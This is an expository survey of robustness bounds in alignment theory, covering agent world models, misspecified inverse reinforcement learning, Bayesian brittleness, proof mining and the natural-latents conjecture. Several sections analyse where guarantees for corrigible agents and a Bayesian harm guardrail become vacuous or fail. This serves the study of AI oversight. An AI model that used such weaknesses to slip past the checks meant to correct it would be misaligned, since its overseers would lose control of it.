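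With 10,000 steps of experience, the error levelled off at 0.031 and hardly fell beyond depth 200. This is about the sampling error to expect from 100 visits to each state and action if five outcomes are equally likely, so the remaining error probably came from inaccuracies in what the agents had learned. These agents all planned with an explicit model learned from data, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a model from agents that have one, but not that agents without an explicit model contain one. The theorem also covers agents without an explicit model, if they meet its premises. It shows that their policies encode the transition probabilities, but leaves open whether they use this information to plan.

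### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the premises. The first extension allows agents to randomize but requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that tosses a coin between the two bets always wins with probability one half, which is at least half of the best achievable probability, and it needs no knowledge of the environment to do so. For lower failure rates, with m attempts, the error is at most

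√(2p(1 − p)L/m) + 2L/(3m) + 1/m, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)].

For 24 attempts and δ = 0.04, this is about 0.19 when p = 0.5 and about 0.09 when p = 0.01. The second figure is nine times the quantity it estimates, mostly because the last two terms don't shrink with p.

The same bound holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or none of it. The goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually try the right action in the right state often enough, and only its first action requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if delay were penalized. The goals must also refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent that could not tell any states apart could be optimal without knowing the environment.

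A third extension assumes less generality. With 24 attempts, the original either-or goal covers all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible sequences of success and failure. Cifuentes uses goals with only two sequences, like those in the experiments, and shows that the error still shrinks, in proportion to (log n)/n, for deterministic agents with a failure rate below one half.

### Building the gap into the rewards

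Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, tries to guarantee safe behaviour by penalizing unsafe actions heavily. In a version of the off-switch game where neither the human nor the agent sees everything, the agent maximizes a weighted sum of five scores: waiting for approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding side effects, and doing the task. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease in that order and are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation.

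In a single round, a violation means acting without approval, shutting down unasked, lying, or causing side effects. The bound is

P(violation) ≤ (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_plan + 4ε_model).

Here ε_plan is the agent's regret and ε_model is the largest error in the learned weighted sum. Each Δ is a margin, the smallest overall loss that one kind of violation can cause the agent. The ε/g argument applies again, with weights that create the gap. Side effects have a margin only if even the smallest side effect carries a penalty of some fixed size.

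With weights of 400, 250, 220, 200 and 1, task scores between −1 and 1, and a smallest side-effect penalty of 0.1, the margins are 158, 238 and 18. Keeping the probability of a violation below 1% requires ε_model to be at most about 0.04, even with perfect planning. Because the score for waiting has a weight of 400, an error of 0.0001 in that score alone reaches this limit. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not help, because it also multiplies the errors by ten.

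The abstract describes the learned scores as having a mean-squared error of ε, but the theorem assumes a limit on the largest error over all possible histories. If the learned score for waiting is wrong by 2 on one history in a million and exact on the rest, its mean-squared error is only 0.000004, but it can contribute an error as large as 800 to the weighted sum, which makes the bound vacuous. Low error on test data therefore can't establish the theorem's assumption without a further argument that covers untested histories.

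The extension to T rounds has a more serious problem. Discounting makes a violation in a late round reduce the agent's total reward by less, so the bound multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹. The theorem also requires every margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward the weights allow in one round (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ plus the largest weighted task score). Otherwise, future rewards could outweigh the loss from a violation now. But Δ₃ can't exceed α₄, the smallest of the four safety weights, so it is less than M/4. The agent must therefore weight the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one (γ < 1/9). At γ = 0.09, the multiplier for ten rounds is about 2.8 billion.

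The multi-round guarantee that people benefit on balance tolerates no error. Nayebi calls it non-vacuous when the agent's lowest expected task score, given no violations, is at least the maximum possible score. The two scores must then be equal, so the formula for the permitted error gives zero.

A designer could instead have the agent maximize each round's weighted sum separately. If the single-round bound then holds in every round, the probability of at least one violation in T rounds is at most T times that bound. However, the agent would no longer plan its task beyond the current round.

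## Deriving bounds when the true model lies outside the assumed class

If the true model is outside the learner's class of models, some error remains however much data the learner gets, and the theorist has to work out how much harm that error can do.

### One theorem under three premises

Suppose a learner chooses among N rules for recognizing spam and picks the one that makes the fewest mistakes on n random emails. *Exact realizability* means that some rule is never wrong. *Approximate realizability* with error ε means that some rule is wrong on at most a fraction ε of emails. The *agnostic* setting assumes nothing about the rules and compares the learner with the best of them, whose error rate is ε\*. The bounds below hold with 95% probability, and the numbers are for N = 1,000.

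| Premise | Bound on the learner's error rate | n = 1,000 | n = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | ln(20N)/n | 1% | 0.01% |
| Approximate | ε + √(2 ln(40N)/n) | ε + 14.6% | ε + 1.5% |
| Agnostic | ε\* + √(2 ln(40N)/n) | ε\* + 14.6% | ε\* + 1.5% |

The exact bound has a short proof. A rule with an error rate above x gets all n emails right with probability at most e^(−xn). There are at most N such rules, so the chance that any of them has a perfect record is at most Ne^(−xn), which is 5% when x = ln(20N)/n. The learner always finds a rule with a perfect record, so with probability at least 95%, that rule's error rate is at most x.

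If every rule is sometimes wrong, there may be no rule with a perfect record, and this proof fails. The conclusion can still be proved by comparing each rule's observed and true error rates, but this cruder proof raises the bound from 1% to 14.6%. A sharper version adds only √(ε ln N/n) + ln N/n to ε, up to constants, so it returns to the exact form as ε goes to zero. The agnostic bound does not require a perfect rule because its guarantee is weaker, and if the best rule is wrong 40% of the time, the learner may be too.

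Recent bounds for reinforcement learning have the same form. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) bounds the total regret over K episodes by the sum of a term that grows like √K and a term proportional to Kε. The bound on average regret per episode therefore levels off at a multiple of ε, and a term of this kind is unavoidable in general. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), the extra term is proportional to the square of the error.

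*Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) sets a good example for theorists. Its experiments violate two premises of its main theorem, so an appendix replaces each premise with a limit on the error and extends the bound to cover both violations. Adding up error terms can still hide how they interact. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong class changes which states a fixed dataset needs to cover, poor coverage amplifies the effect of a wrong class, and there is not yet a sharp analysis of their combined effect.

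### How a search magnifies a small error

In the spam example, ε enters the bound without being multiplied by anything. This changes when the learner has to find the best action.

Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, study a learner facing a huge number of actions. A list of d numbers, called features, describes each action, and every action's reward is within ε of a linear function of its features. The learner can try an action and see its exact reward. Their method has three steps:

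1. Choose about 4d ln(ln d) + 16 actions whose features are well spread out.
2. Try those actions and fit a linear function to their rewards.
3. Pick the action with the highest predicted reward.

The fit can magnify the error from ε to as much as ε(1 + √(2d)) on untried actions, so the chosen action is within 2ε(1 + √(2d)) of the best one.

Guaranteeing much less error can be infeasible, because for some sets of features a loss below Δ takes at least ½exp((d − 1)ε²/(8Δ²)) tries on average. The proof relies on the fact that a high-dimensional space contains exponentially many directions that are nearly perpendicular to each other. Each action has one of these directions as its features, and one action earns Δ while all the others earn 0. A linear function that points in the good action's direction can assign Δ to that action and a value between −ε and ε to every other action. The rewards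 are therefore within ε of linear whichever action is the good one, so the features don't help the learner find it.

With d = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the formulas give:

| Permitted loss | Tries |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | at least 18 trillion |
| 0.003 | at least 530,000 |
| 0.005 | at least 74 |
| 0.092 | about 7,750 are enough |

The two formulas leave a wide gap between 0.005 and 0.092. If ε were 0.01, the method would guarantee a loss of at most about 0.91, which is almost vacuous.

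The factor of √d disappears if the learner only has to predict rewards well on average, for actions drawn from the same distribution as its data, because missing one good action among trillions hardly affects an average. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) applies the trade-off between √d and ε to choosing how many features to use. Going from 100 features to 400 doubles √d, so it improves the guarantee only if it cuts ε by more than half.

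Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that an agent acting over H steps may need a number of trial runs exponential in H, even if it knows all the transition probabilities and linear functions of d features approximate the value of every policy with an error of order √(H/d). For agents with access to a simulator, Lattimore and colleagues give a method with a loss of order ε√d/(1 − γ)², where ε is the approximation error and γ is the discount factor. For d = 1,000, ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is about 316 before constants, although no return can exceed 100 when rewards are at most 1.

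### Inferring rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from someone's behaviour. It needs a behavioural model, which predicts the policy that a person with a given reward function would follow. The optimality model predicts that people take only the best actions. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts that they take each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. A larger β means fewer mistakes. The maximal causal entropy model predicts that they maximize their return plus a bonus for acting randomly. Real people don't follow any of these models exactly.

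Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in the behavioral model still leave the learned reward exactly equivalent to the true one. Under the optimality model, no error does. If equivalent rewards only need to have the same optimal policies, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. If they need to rank all policies identically, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, which just rescales the reward. None of the three models they studied is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would give similar rankings, but left this case for later work.

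Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found no such guarantee. They used a STARC distance between rewards, scaled to run from 0 to 1. In their definition, a model is ε-robust to a person who behaves differently from its predictions if four conditions hold:

1. Any reward that the learner could infer from the person's behaviour is within ε of the true one.
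2. The same would be true if the model were correct.
3. The person never follows a policy that the model considers impossible.
4. The person's behaviour really does differ from the model's predictions for some reward.

For the Boltzmann and causal entropy models, they proved that this holds exactly when the person always behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of the true one. So the reward the person acts on may differ from the true one by any amount of shaping, shifting or rescaling, plus a change that is small relative to the size of the standardized reward.

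Skalse and Abate proved that a policy close to the model's prediction guarantees an inferred reward close to the true one only if very different rewards always produce clearly different policies. No continuous behavioural model has that property. For example, suppose a person values tea 0.01 more than coffee. The Boltzmann-rational model with β = 1 predicts that they will choose tea 50.25% of the time. If they choose it 49.75% of the time, the learner infers the opposite preference, and the distance between the inferred and true rewards is 1, the maximum.

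But a person who gets coffee loses only 0.01, and a bound on value still holds. Suppose there are m actions and the observed probabilities are within e of the Boltzmann model's predictions. The action that looks best, meaning the one with the highest observed probability, then has a predicted probability within 2e of the highest predicted probability, which is at least 1/m. Its value is therefore at most −ln(1 − 2me)/β below the best, as long as 2me is below 1. By the performance difference lemma, an agent that always takes the action that looks best has regret of at most this amount divided by 1 − γ. For β = 1, four actions and e = 0.01, the loss per step is at most 0.083. This bound applies only in the environment where the learner observed the person.

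### A slightly wrong discount factor

Skalse and Abate also proved that if the assumed discount factor is wrong by any amount, however small, nothing guarantees a reward error below 0.5. The two-room world shows why. A Boltzmann-rational person earns 1 for each step that begins in room B, and has a discount factor of 0.9. A learner who assumes 0.91 can explain the person's behaviour perfectly with a reward of 0.989 for each such step. The learner can also add any potential shaping calculated with 0.91 without changing the predicted behaviour. With a potential of −1,000 in B and 0 in A, the learned reward is:

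| Move | Learned reward |
|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 |
| A to B | −910 |
| Stay in B | 90.989 |
| B to A | 1,000.989 |

Going to B and staying there is worth 10 with a discount factor of 0.91 but −91 with 0.9, so an agent that plans with this reward and the person's real discount factor of 0.9 never leaves A. If the agent plans with 0.91 as well, the two mistakes cancel and it goes to B.

The failure requires large rewards. The potential in B has to be below about −89 to keep the agent in A, and this threshold moves further below zero as the error in the discount factor shrinks. If the learner considers only rewards between −1 and 1, changing the discount factor from 0.91 to 0.9 changes any return by at most 1.11. The person's regret is then at most twice that, or about 2.2 out of a possible 9. With any fixed limit on rewards, a small enough error in the discount factor is therefore safe,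 but without a limit the failure can occur however small the error is.

The result for wrong transition probabilities is similar. If the learner believes that an action leads to two states with equal probability, and the rewards for reaching them are 1,000 and −1,000, it calculates an expected reward of 0. If the real probabilities are 51% and 49%, the expected reward is 20.

### A condition that restores the bound

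Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They describe the reward with a list of parameters θ, assume that a single θ fits the data best, and measure the squared distance between the true and inferred parameters.

Hong and colleagues' first theorem is a negative result for continuous actions. For any dataset and any ε above 0, there is a possible person whose policy has a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the assumed model of less than ε in every state, but for whom the squared error is more than half its largest possible value. The proof changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the dataset. Hong and colleagues consider such a case unlikely in practice.

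The second theorem assumes that the person's policy and the model are both *strongly log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards at a rate of at least c as θ changes. The expected squared error is then at most 2D/c, where D is the average divergence between the person and the model in the situations the person visits.

The constant c can be very small, because people who choose more decisively reveal less about how strong their preferences are. For a Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1 between two options whose values differ by θ, c is 0.105 if θ lies between −2 and 2, but only 0.0066 if θ lies between −5 and 5. With D = 0.001, the bound allows a typical error in θ of about 0.14 in the first case and 0.55 in the second.

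Hong and colleagues also show that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity. Potential shaping does not change a person's policy, so the log-probabilities have no curvature in that direction and c would be 0. The assumption therefore excludes the rewards that the two-room example relies on. Skalse and Abate object that real problems usually have many rewards that fit equally well, that rewards with opposite rankings can be close in squared distance, and that Hong and colleagues do not establish when log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues themselves give a simple navigation problem where it fails.

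In experiments with grid worlds and a lunar landing game, the reward error shrank steadily as the human model improved. This also held with a policy learned from ten people's demonstrations. The result is encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so the experiments could not test for problems that arise when many rewards fit the same behaviour.

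Newer work often gives the error in the behavioural model its own term:

- *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error in the learned distribution of behaviour by a divergence between the truth and the assumed class, plus terms for limited data and imperfect optimization.
- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) bounds the error in the reward. Errors in the estimated policy count 1/(1 − γ) times over, and more if the data cover some states poorly.
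- *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that some reward near the true one explains the expert's behaviour, much like Skalse and Abate's condition. The learned reward then transfers to new environments as well as the expert's own behaviour does, apart from the usual estimation error.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) avoids choosing a behavioural model by training a system to map behaviour directly to rewards, using behaviour collected on tasks with known rewards. The theorist must instead assume that people behave similarly on new tasks.

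### Bayesian brittleness

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each model and updates it on the data to get a posterior. If the truth is outside the class, under regularity conditions the posterior settles on the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. That model can be very wrong about rare events. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013), in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, consider a learner whose models are all normal distributions. The learner will get the mean and standard deviation right, but can underestimate the probability of a result at least six standard deviations from the mean by a factor of 14 million.

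Their main theorems concern models that are only slightly wrong. Bayesian conclusions are robust when there are finitely many possible outcomes, but when outcomes are continuous and the measurements are precise enough, an arbitrarily small change to the model in total variation can move the posterior estimate of a quantity to anywhere in the range that the original models allow.

In one example, a learner wants to estimate the mean of an unknown distribution between 0 and 1, and observes a single value very close to 0.5. Each of the learner's models has a parameter θ, and the model's mean is close to 1 when θ is close to 1. If the density of every model with θ below 0.999 is divided by a billion in a tiny interval around 0.5, the new models are almost identical to the old ones in total variation. But only the models with θ above 0.999 still give the observation a reasonable probability, so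 the estimate jumps from 0.5 to nearly 1.

*Is Bayesian inference "brittle"?*, a reply from Los Alamos National Laboratory, points out that these extreme models depend on the observed data. Someone who had to choose where to put the gap before seeing the data would almost always choose wrongly. Owhadi and colleagues answer that the standard check of a Bayesian analysis also looks for the worst prior after the data are in, so this objection would dismiss that check too. Michael Evans, a statistician who reviewed a later paper on the result, notes that the result depends on the class of priors and the measure of robustness. The statistician Larry Wasserman wrote in *Wasserman on Wasserman* (2013) that he considered the challenge unanswered.

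Requiring every model to give the data a similar probability does not easily solve the problem. In another of the paper's examples, if these probabilities are all equal, the highest possible posterior estimate is 0.5, the same as before seeing the data, so the estimate is robust but the data have no effect on it. If each model's probability for the data can range from half to twice a reference value, the highest estimate rises to 0.8, and if it can range from a tenth to ten times that value, the highest estimate rises to 0.99.

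The reply from Los Alamos seems right about ordinary statistical work, where nobody designs the model's errors around the data. Owhadi and Scovel (2014), in *Qualitative Robustness in Bayesian Inference*, therefore study how the whole distribution of posteriors changes when the data are random. Even with random data, a small change to the prior can matter if it removes all the models near the truth, because no amount of data can restore them. Stability also depends on how the distance between models is measured. Hong and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Björn Sprungk that Bayesian inference is stable under a different measure.

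### A bound on harm that needs the truth in the prior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayesian learning to decide whether an AI system's proposed action is too dangerous. Each theory in a countable class predicts the data and gives a probability that the action causes harm. The paper assumes that the class contains the true theory, which has prior probability P\*.

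The method ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. If α is less than pP\*, then with probability at least 1 − p, the true theory stays in this set forever, even if the data are not independent. When it does, the highest harm probability that any theory in the set assigns to an action is at least as high as the true one, so a guardrail can block any action for which this highest probability exceeds a chosen limit.

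The guarantee weakens as P\* shrinks. Bengio and colleagues tested it on a game with 1,024 equally likely theories, in which a reward above some threshold causes an explosion. For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.00005. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α close to 1, it usually underestimated the risk of dangerous actions. The true theory was always in the class, so the experiment does not test what happens when it lies outside.

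If P\* is zero, no α satisfies the condition. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the theories with the smallest divergence from the truth, but such a theory can badly underestimate harm. Suppose an action causes harm 10% of the time, and the only two theories put this at 1% and 50%. The truth's divergence is 0.14 from the first theory and 0.37 from the second. After 1,000 observations, the odds in favour of the first are typically around 10⁹⁷ to 1. The set then contains only that theory, and a guardrail with a limit of 5% allows the action. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem whether bounds that use only partial explanations of the data could remove the need for one completely correct theory.

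*Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, tries to weaken this premise. Its hypotheses are sets of probability distributions, and the agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value over a set. For example, a learner with only the hypotheses "30% heads" and "70% heads" cannot represent a fair coin, but the hypothesis "between 30% and 70% heads" includes it. The truth still has to satisfy at least one hypothesis, but that hypothesis can leave most of the world undescribed. The guarantee is correspondingly weaker because it covers only what the agent could achieve in the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

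## Replacing "for small enough error" with explicit constants

Some proofs show that a conclusion survives small enough departures from the assumptions but give no way to calculate how small. The compactness argument for "almost implies near" is one, because it uses only the equation's continuity. For the equation xᵏ = 0, we can calculate the tolerance directly. To guarantee that x is within 0.1 of the solution, |xᵏ| must be at most 0.1ᵏ, which is 0.01 for k = 2 and 10⁻²⁰ for k = 20. The compactness proof is the same for both values of k, so it can't give either tolerance.

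### Waiting for a sequence to settle

Suppose we record an agent's success rate on a fixed test after every round of training, and the rate never falls. The rates form a sequence x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ … between 0 and 1. Every such sequence converges, so for any ε > 0 there is a round N after which the rate never rises by more than ε. But no formula gives N from ε alone, because the rate could stay at 0 for any number of rounds and then jump to 1.

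Terence Tao's *Soft analysis, hard analysis, and the finite convergence principle* (2007) describes a version that does give an explicit number. It requires the rate to rise by at most ε over a limited stretch of rounds, rather than over all later rounds. We choose the length of the stretch, F(N), in advance, and it may depend on the round N where the stretch starts. For example, if ε = 0.1 and F(N) = N, the rate may rise by at most 0.1 between round N and round 2N.

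1. Mark rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024. The marks divide the sequence into ten stretches, each running from some N to 2N.
2. If the rate rose by more than 0.1 on every stretch, it would rise by more than 1 in total, which is impossible.
3. At least one of the ten stretches is therefore quiet enough, so 1,024 rounds always suffice.

For example, if the rate starts at 0 and rises by 0.11 with each doubling of the round number until it reaches 1, the first quiet stretch starts at round 291. The same proof works for any F. Each mark is the previous mark N plus F(N), and the number of stretches is 1/ε, rounded up.

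| Required length F(N) | Marks | Rounds that suffice for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 6, 11, 16, … | 51 |
| N | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | 1,024 |
| 2ᴺ | 1, 3, 11, 2,059, … | the fifth of eleven marks already has 620 digits |

The rate can still change after a quiet stretch. If it jumps from 0 to 1 at round one million, for example, the stretch from round 1 to round 2 already meets the requirement. Tao calls this temporary stability *metastability* and shows that requiring the finite statement for every F is equivalent to ordinary convergence.

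The last row of the table is typical of what can happen when someone makes such a proof explicit. The Szemerédi regularity lemma in graph theory divides any large network into groups so that the links between most pairs of groups look random. Its proof uses an F that grows exponentially, which gives enormous bounds, and Timothy Gowers proved that bounds of this kind are unavoidable. A slower-growing F gives much smaller bounds but a weaker lemma, which is still strong enough for some uses.

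### Proof mining

Logicians have turned such rewriting into a general method. Georg Kreisel started "unwinding" proofs in the 1950s, and Ulrich Kohlenbach and collaborators developed this into *proof mining*, which extracts explicit bounds from proofs that appear to contain none. *Proof mining in metric fixed point theory and ergodic theory* (2009), a survey, describes the main tool, Kohlenbach's procedure for turning each statement in a proof into a version with explicit bounds. General theorems guarantee that this works for large classes of proofs. In practice, the analyst puts the theorem into a suitable logical form, identifies the few steps that need a number, and finishes with an ordinary proof without reference to logic.

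Even this method can't always produce a rate of convergence. Gerhardy, in *Functional interpretation and the finite convergence principle*, cites Ernst Specker's sequences, which a computer can generate term by term even though no program can compute how soon they get close to their limits. To build one, we number all computer programs, run them side by side, and add 2⁻ᵏ to a running total when program k halts. The total never falls and never exceeds 1, so it converges. If we could compute, for every k, a time after which the total rises by less than 2⁻ᵏ, we could decide whether each program halts, because program k would run forever if it were still running at that time. No algorithm can decide this for every program, so none can compute those times for every k.

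When no computable convergence rate is available, a bound on metastability is usually the best substitute. *Abstract strongly convergent variants of the proximal point algorithm* (2021) notes that convergence rates for the iterative methods of convex optimization may be uncomputable, but that Kohlenbach's theorems guarantee a computable bound on metastability. Full rates are often available for weaker conclusions. For example, according to *Quantitative asymptotic regularity results for the composition of two mappings* (2015), one can usually get a full rate for the claim that successive steps of such a method become arbitrarily small.

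Proof mining also shows which steps keep a proof from giving an explicit bound. By the mean ergodic theorem, certain long-run averages converge. A standard proof gives no rate of convergence, and Avigad, Gerhardy and Towsner (2007), in *Local stability of ergodic averages*, traced this to its use of the convergence of bounded monotone sequences. Anyone who can bound how fast one particular sequence computed from the problem converges can compute a rate for the theorem. An alignment theorist can do a rough version of this by hand, by finding each step that asserts the existence of a limit, a subsequence or a threshold and asking what would give an explicit bound there.

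### Natural latents

One theorem in alignment went more than a year without a valid constant. It concerns *latent variables*, which are quantities that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a die. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents that make the same predictions but may use different latent variables, and ask when one agent can be sure that its latents are functions of the other's. If an AI system's concepts were functions of the latents in a person's model of the same data, that model would contain the information needed to translate them.

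The conditions use two quantities, both measured in bits. The *conditional entropy* H(Λ|X) is the average amount of information still missing about Λ once we know X. The *conditional mutual information* I(X;Y|Λ) is the average amount that X and Y still reveal about each other once we know Λ. For two observations X and Y, a latent Λ is a *stochastic natural latent* with error ε if:

- I(X;Y|Λ) ≤ ε, so Λ accounts for nearly all of the connection between X and Y (*mediation*).
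- I(Y;Λ|X) ≤ ε and I(X;Λ|Y) ≤ ε, so either observation says nearly as much about Λ as both together (*redundancy*).

A *deterministic natural latent* must meet the same mediation condition, but its redundancy conditions are H(Λ|X) ≤ ε and H(Λ|Y) ≤ ε, so each observation must nearly determine Λ. These conditions are stronger because, once X is known, learning Y can reduce the uncertainty about Λ by at most H(Λ|X).

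Deterministic latents give a guarantee with a small constant. Let M be the other agent's latent, with a mediation error of at most ε.

1. Even without M, seeing X leaves at most H(Λ|X) bits of Λ open. So I(X;Λ|M) is at least H(Λ|M) − H(Λ|X).
2. Given M, what X reveals about Λ is at most what it reveals about Y, plus whatever Y leaves open about Λ. So I(X;Λ|M) is at most I(X;Y|M) + H(Λ|Y).
3. Together these give H(Λ|M) ≤ I(X;Y|M) + H(Λ|X) + H(Λ|Y) ≤ 3ε.

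In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 flips. Λ is the majority result in the first batch, and M is the bias. The first batch determines Λ exactly, the second leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the mediation error of M is zero. So knowing the bias must leave at most about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ, and the actual amount is about 0.041 bits.

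Stochastic latents have no such guarantee. A stochastic natural latent still meets all three conditions if we attach an unrelated coin toss to it, but no other agent's latent needs to contain the toss. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable errors also exists.

### Why the exact case is easy

If all the errors are zero, we can construct the deterministic latent. Let Γ be the posterior distribution over Λ given the data.

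1. By redundancy, this distribution is the same whether the person sees X, Y or both. So X alone determines Γ, and so does Y alone.
2. Once we know Γ, the data say nothing more about Λ. The probabilities of X and Y given Γ are therefore the same as those given Γ and any possible value of Λ.
3. Given Λ, X and Y are independent. They stay independent when we also learn Γ, because each of them fixes Γ separately.

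For any fixed number of possible outcomes, compactness extends this to small errors, so if the stochastic errors are small enough, some deterministic latent has errors as small as we like. But this argument gives no explicit threshold for "small enough", and the threshold might shrink toward zero as the number of outcomes grows, as it does for almost commuting unitary matrices.

Suppose a biased die's chance of landing on six is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. X records which of the first 500 rolls were sixes, and Y does the same for the next 500. The bias Λ is a stochastic natural latent with a mediation error of zero and two redundancy errors of about half a bit, because doubling the number of rolls narrows an estimate by a factor of √2. But H(Λ|X) is infinite, since 500 rolls can't determine every digit of the bias. The construction from the exact case also fails. X and Y give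 similar estimates but rarely identical ones, so the posterior distribution given X is no longer a function of Y.

We can repair this by rounding. Divide the range of possible estimates into bins, and let Γ be the bin that contains the estimate from X. Then X fixes Γ exactly, and the other two errors pull in opposite directions. With many rolls, and measuring the bins in standard errors (the typical error of an estimate from X), they are approximately:

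| Bin width | Bits of Γ left open by Y | Mediation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.58 | 0.03 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 1.96 | 2.1 |

Narrow bins are hard to identify from Y, and wide bins discard information that X and Y share. The total error in the middle row is only 25% more than the 1 bit for the bias itself. It is hard to show that one factor works for every pair of observations, including pairs with no numerical quantity to round.

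### A factor of nine that failed

In April 2025, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof of a bound that held for errors of every size, and said a factor of 2 or 3 would be fine. That August they announced their own proof, with a factor of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They first replaced Λ with a *resampled* latent, drawn from the distribution of Λ given Y alone. The new latent is independent of X given Y, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. They then took a latent that kept this error at zero and made the other two as small as possible, and showed that merging some of its values made it deterministic.

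The second half worked much as in the exact case, so the first half had to handle all the approximation. It relied on a lemma that resampling multiplies the errors by at most 9, which Wentworth and Lorell published on 21 August as *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They argued that it was enough to consider tiny errors, because mixing Λ with a constant scales all its errors down together. For tiny errors, they replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a squared distance and derived the factor of 9 geometrically.

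That replacement is accurate when the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and the scaling never changes that ratio. If an outcome has probability 100z under one distribution and z under the other, the divergence of the first from the second is about 2.2 times the squared-distance approximation, however small z is. The discrepancy grows without limit as the ratio increases.

Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found the mistake in October, after setting out to improve the factor. They recall in *Small steps towards proving stochastic deterministic natural* that it took about 20 hours of working through the proof. Their first counterexample to the lemma had a ratio above 10, and later ones had ratios that grew without limit. Wentworth and Lorell's own numerical search had suggested a factor of about 8, but such a search can only show that a constant is too small, not that it is large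 enough. Wentworth and Lorell had also seen cases like the counterexamples, but had taken them for numerical error. This was understandable, since one of the strengthened examples uses probabilities around 10⁻⁹⁰, and ordinary computer arithmetic made the worst cases look like noise.

The lemma holds with a different measure of error, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is the mean of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of two distributions from their average. Its square root obeys the triangle inequality, so the error along a chain of steps can be bounded by adding the square roots of the errors at each step. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, October 2025) uses this to show that if the relevant errors are a and b, the resampled latent's error is at most (2√a + √b)², which is at most 5(a + b). When a = b, the first bound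 is 9a.

A small Jensen–Shannon divergence doesn't guarantee a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, so this did not restore the original theorem. One reader suggested that the two measures behave so differently because the Kullback–Leibler divergence averages over the true distribution and gives little weight to outcomes that are rare there, but resampling can make those outcomes much more common.

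The counterexamples refuted the lemma but left the conjecture open. Harwood and Gillen looked for distributions where the best deterministic latent was much worse than the best stochastic one. The largest ratio they found between the two total errors was about 1.82, for two fair bits that agree 89% of the time. For these two bits, a constant latent has a mediation error of 0.5 bits, and copying either bit leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty given the other. A stochastic latent reduces the total error to about 0.275 bits.

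Harwood points out in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* that these two simple latents are always available, so the best deterministic error is never more than the smallest of I(X;Y), H(X|Y) and H(Y|X). Harwood and Gillen hoped to finish the proof by showing that a stochastic latent can't do much better than that minimum. But suppose X and Y are strings of 2k random bits that share their first k bits and are otherwise independent. All three quantities equal k, yet the shared bits are a natural latent with zero error, so a proof has to use latents that copy only part of an observation.

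### The proof of August 2026

On 11 August 2026, after about a month of work with large language models, Lorell published a new proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observations with finitely many outcomes, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic latent. The errors are the original ones, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The factor is nearly 200 times the one in the failed proof, but it is the same for any number of outcomes, which the compactness argument could not provide.

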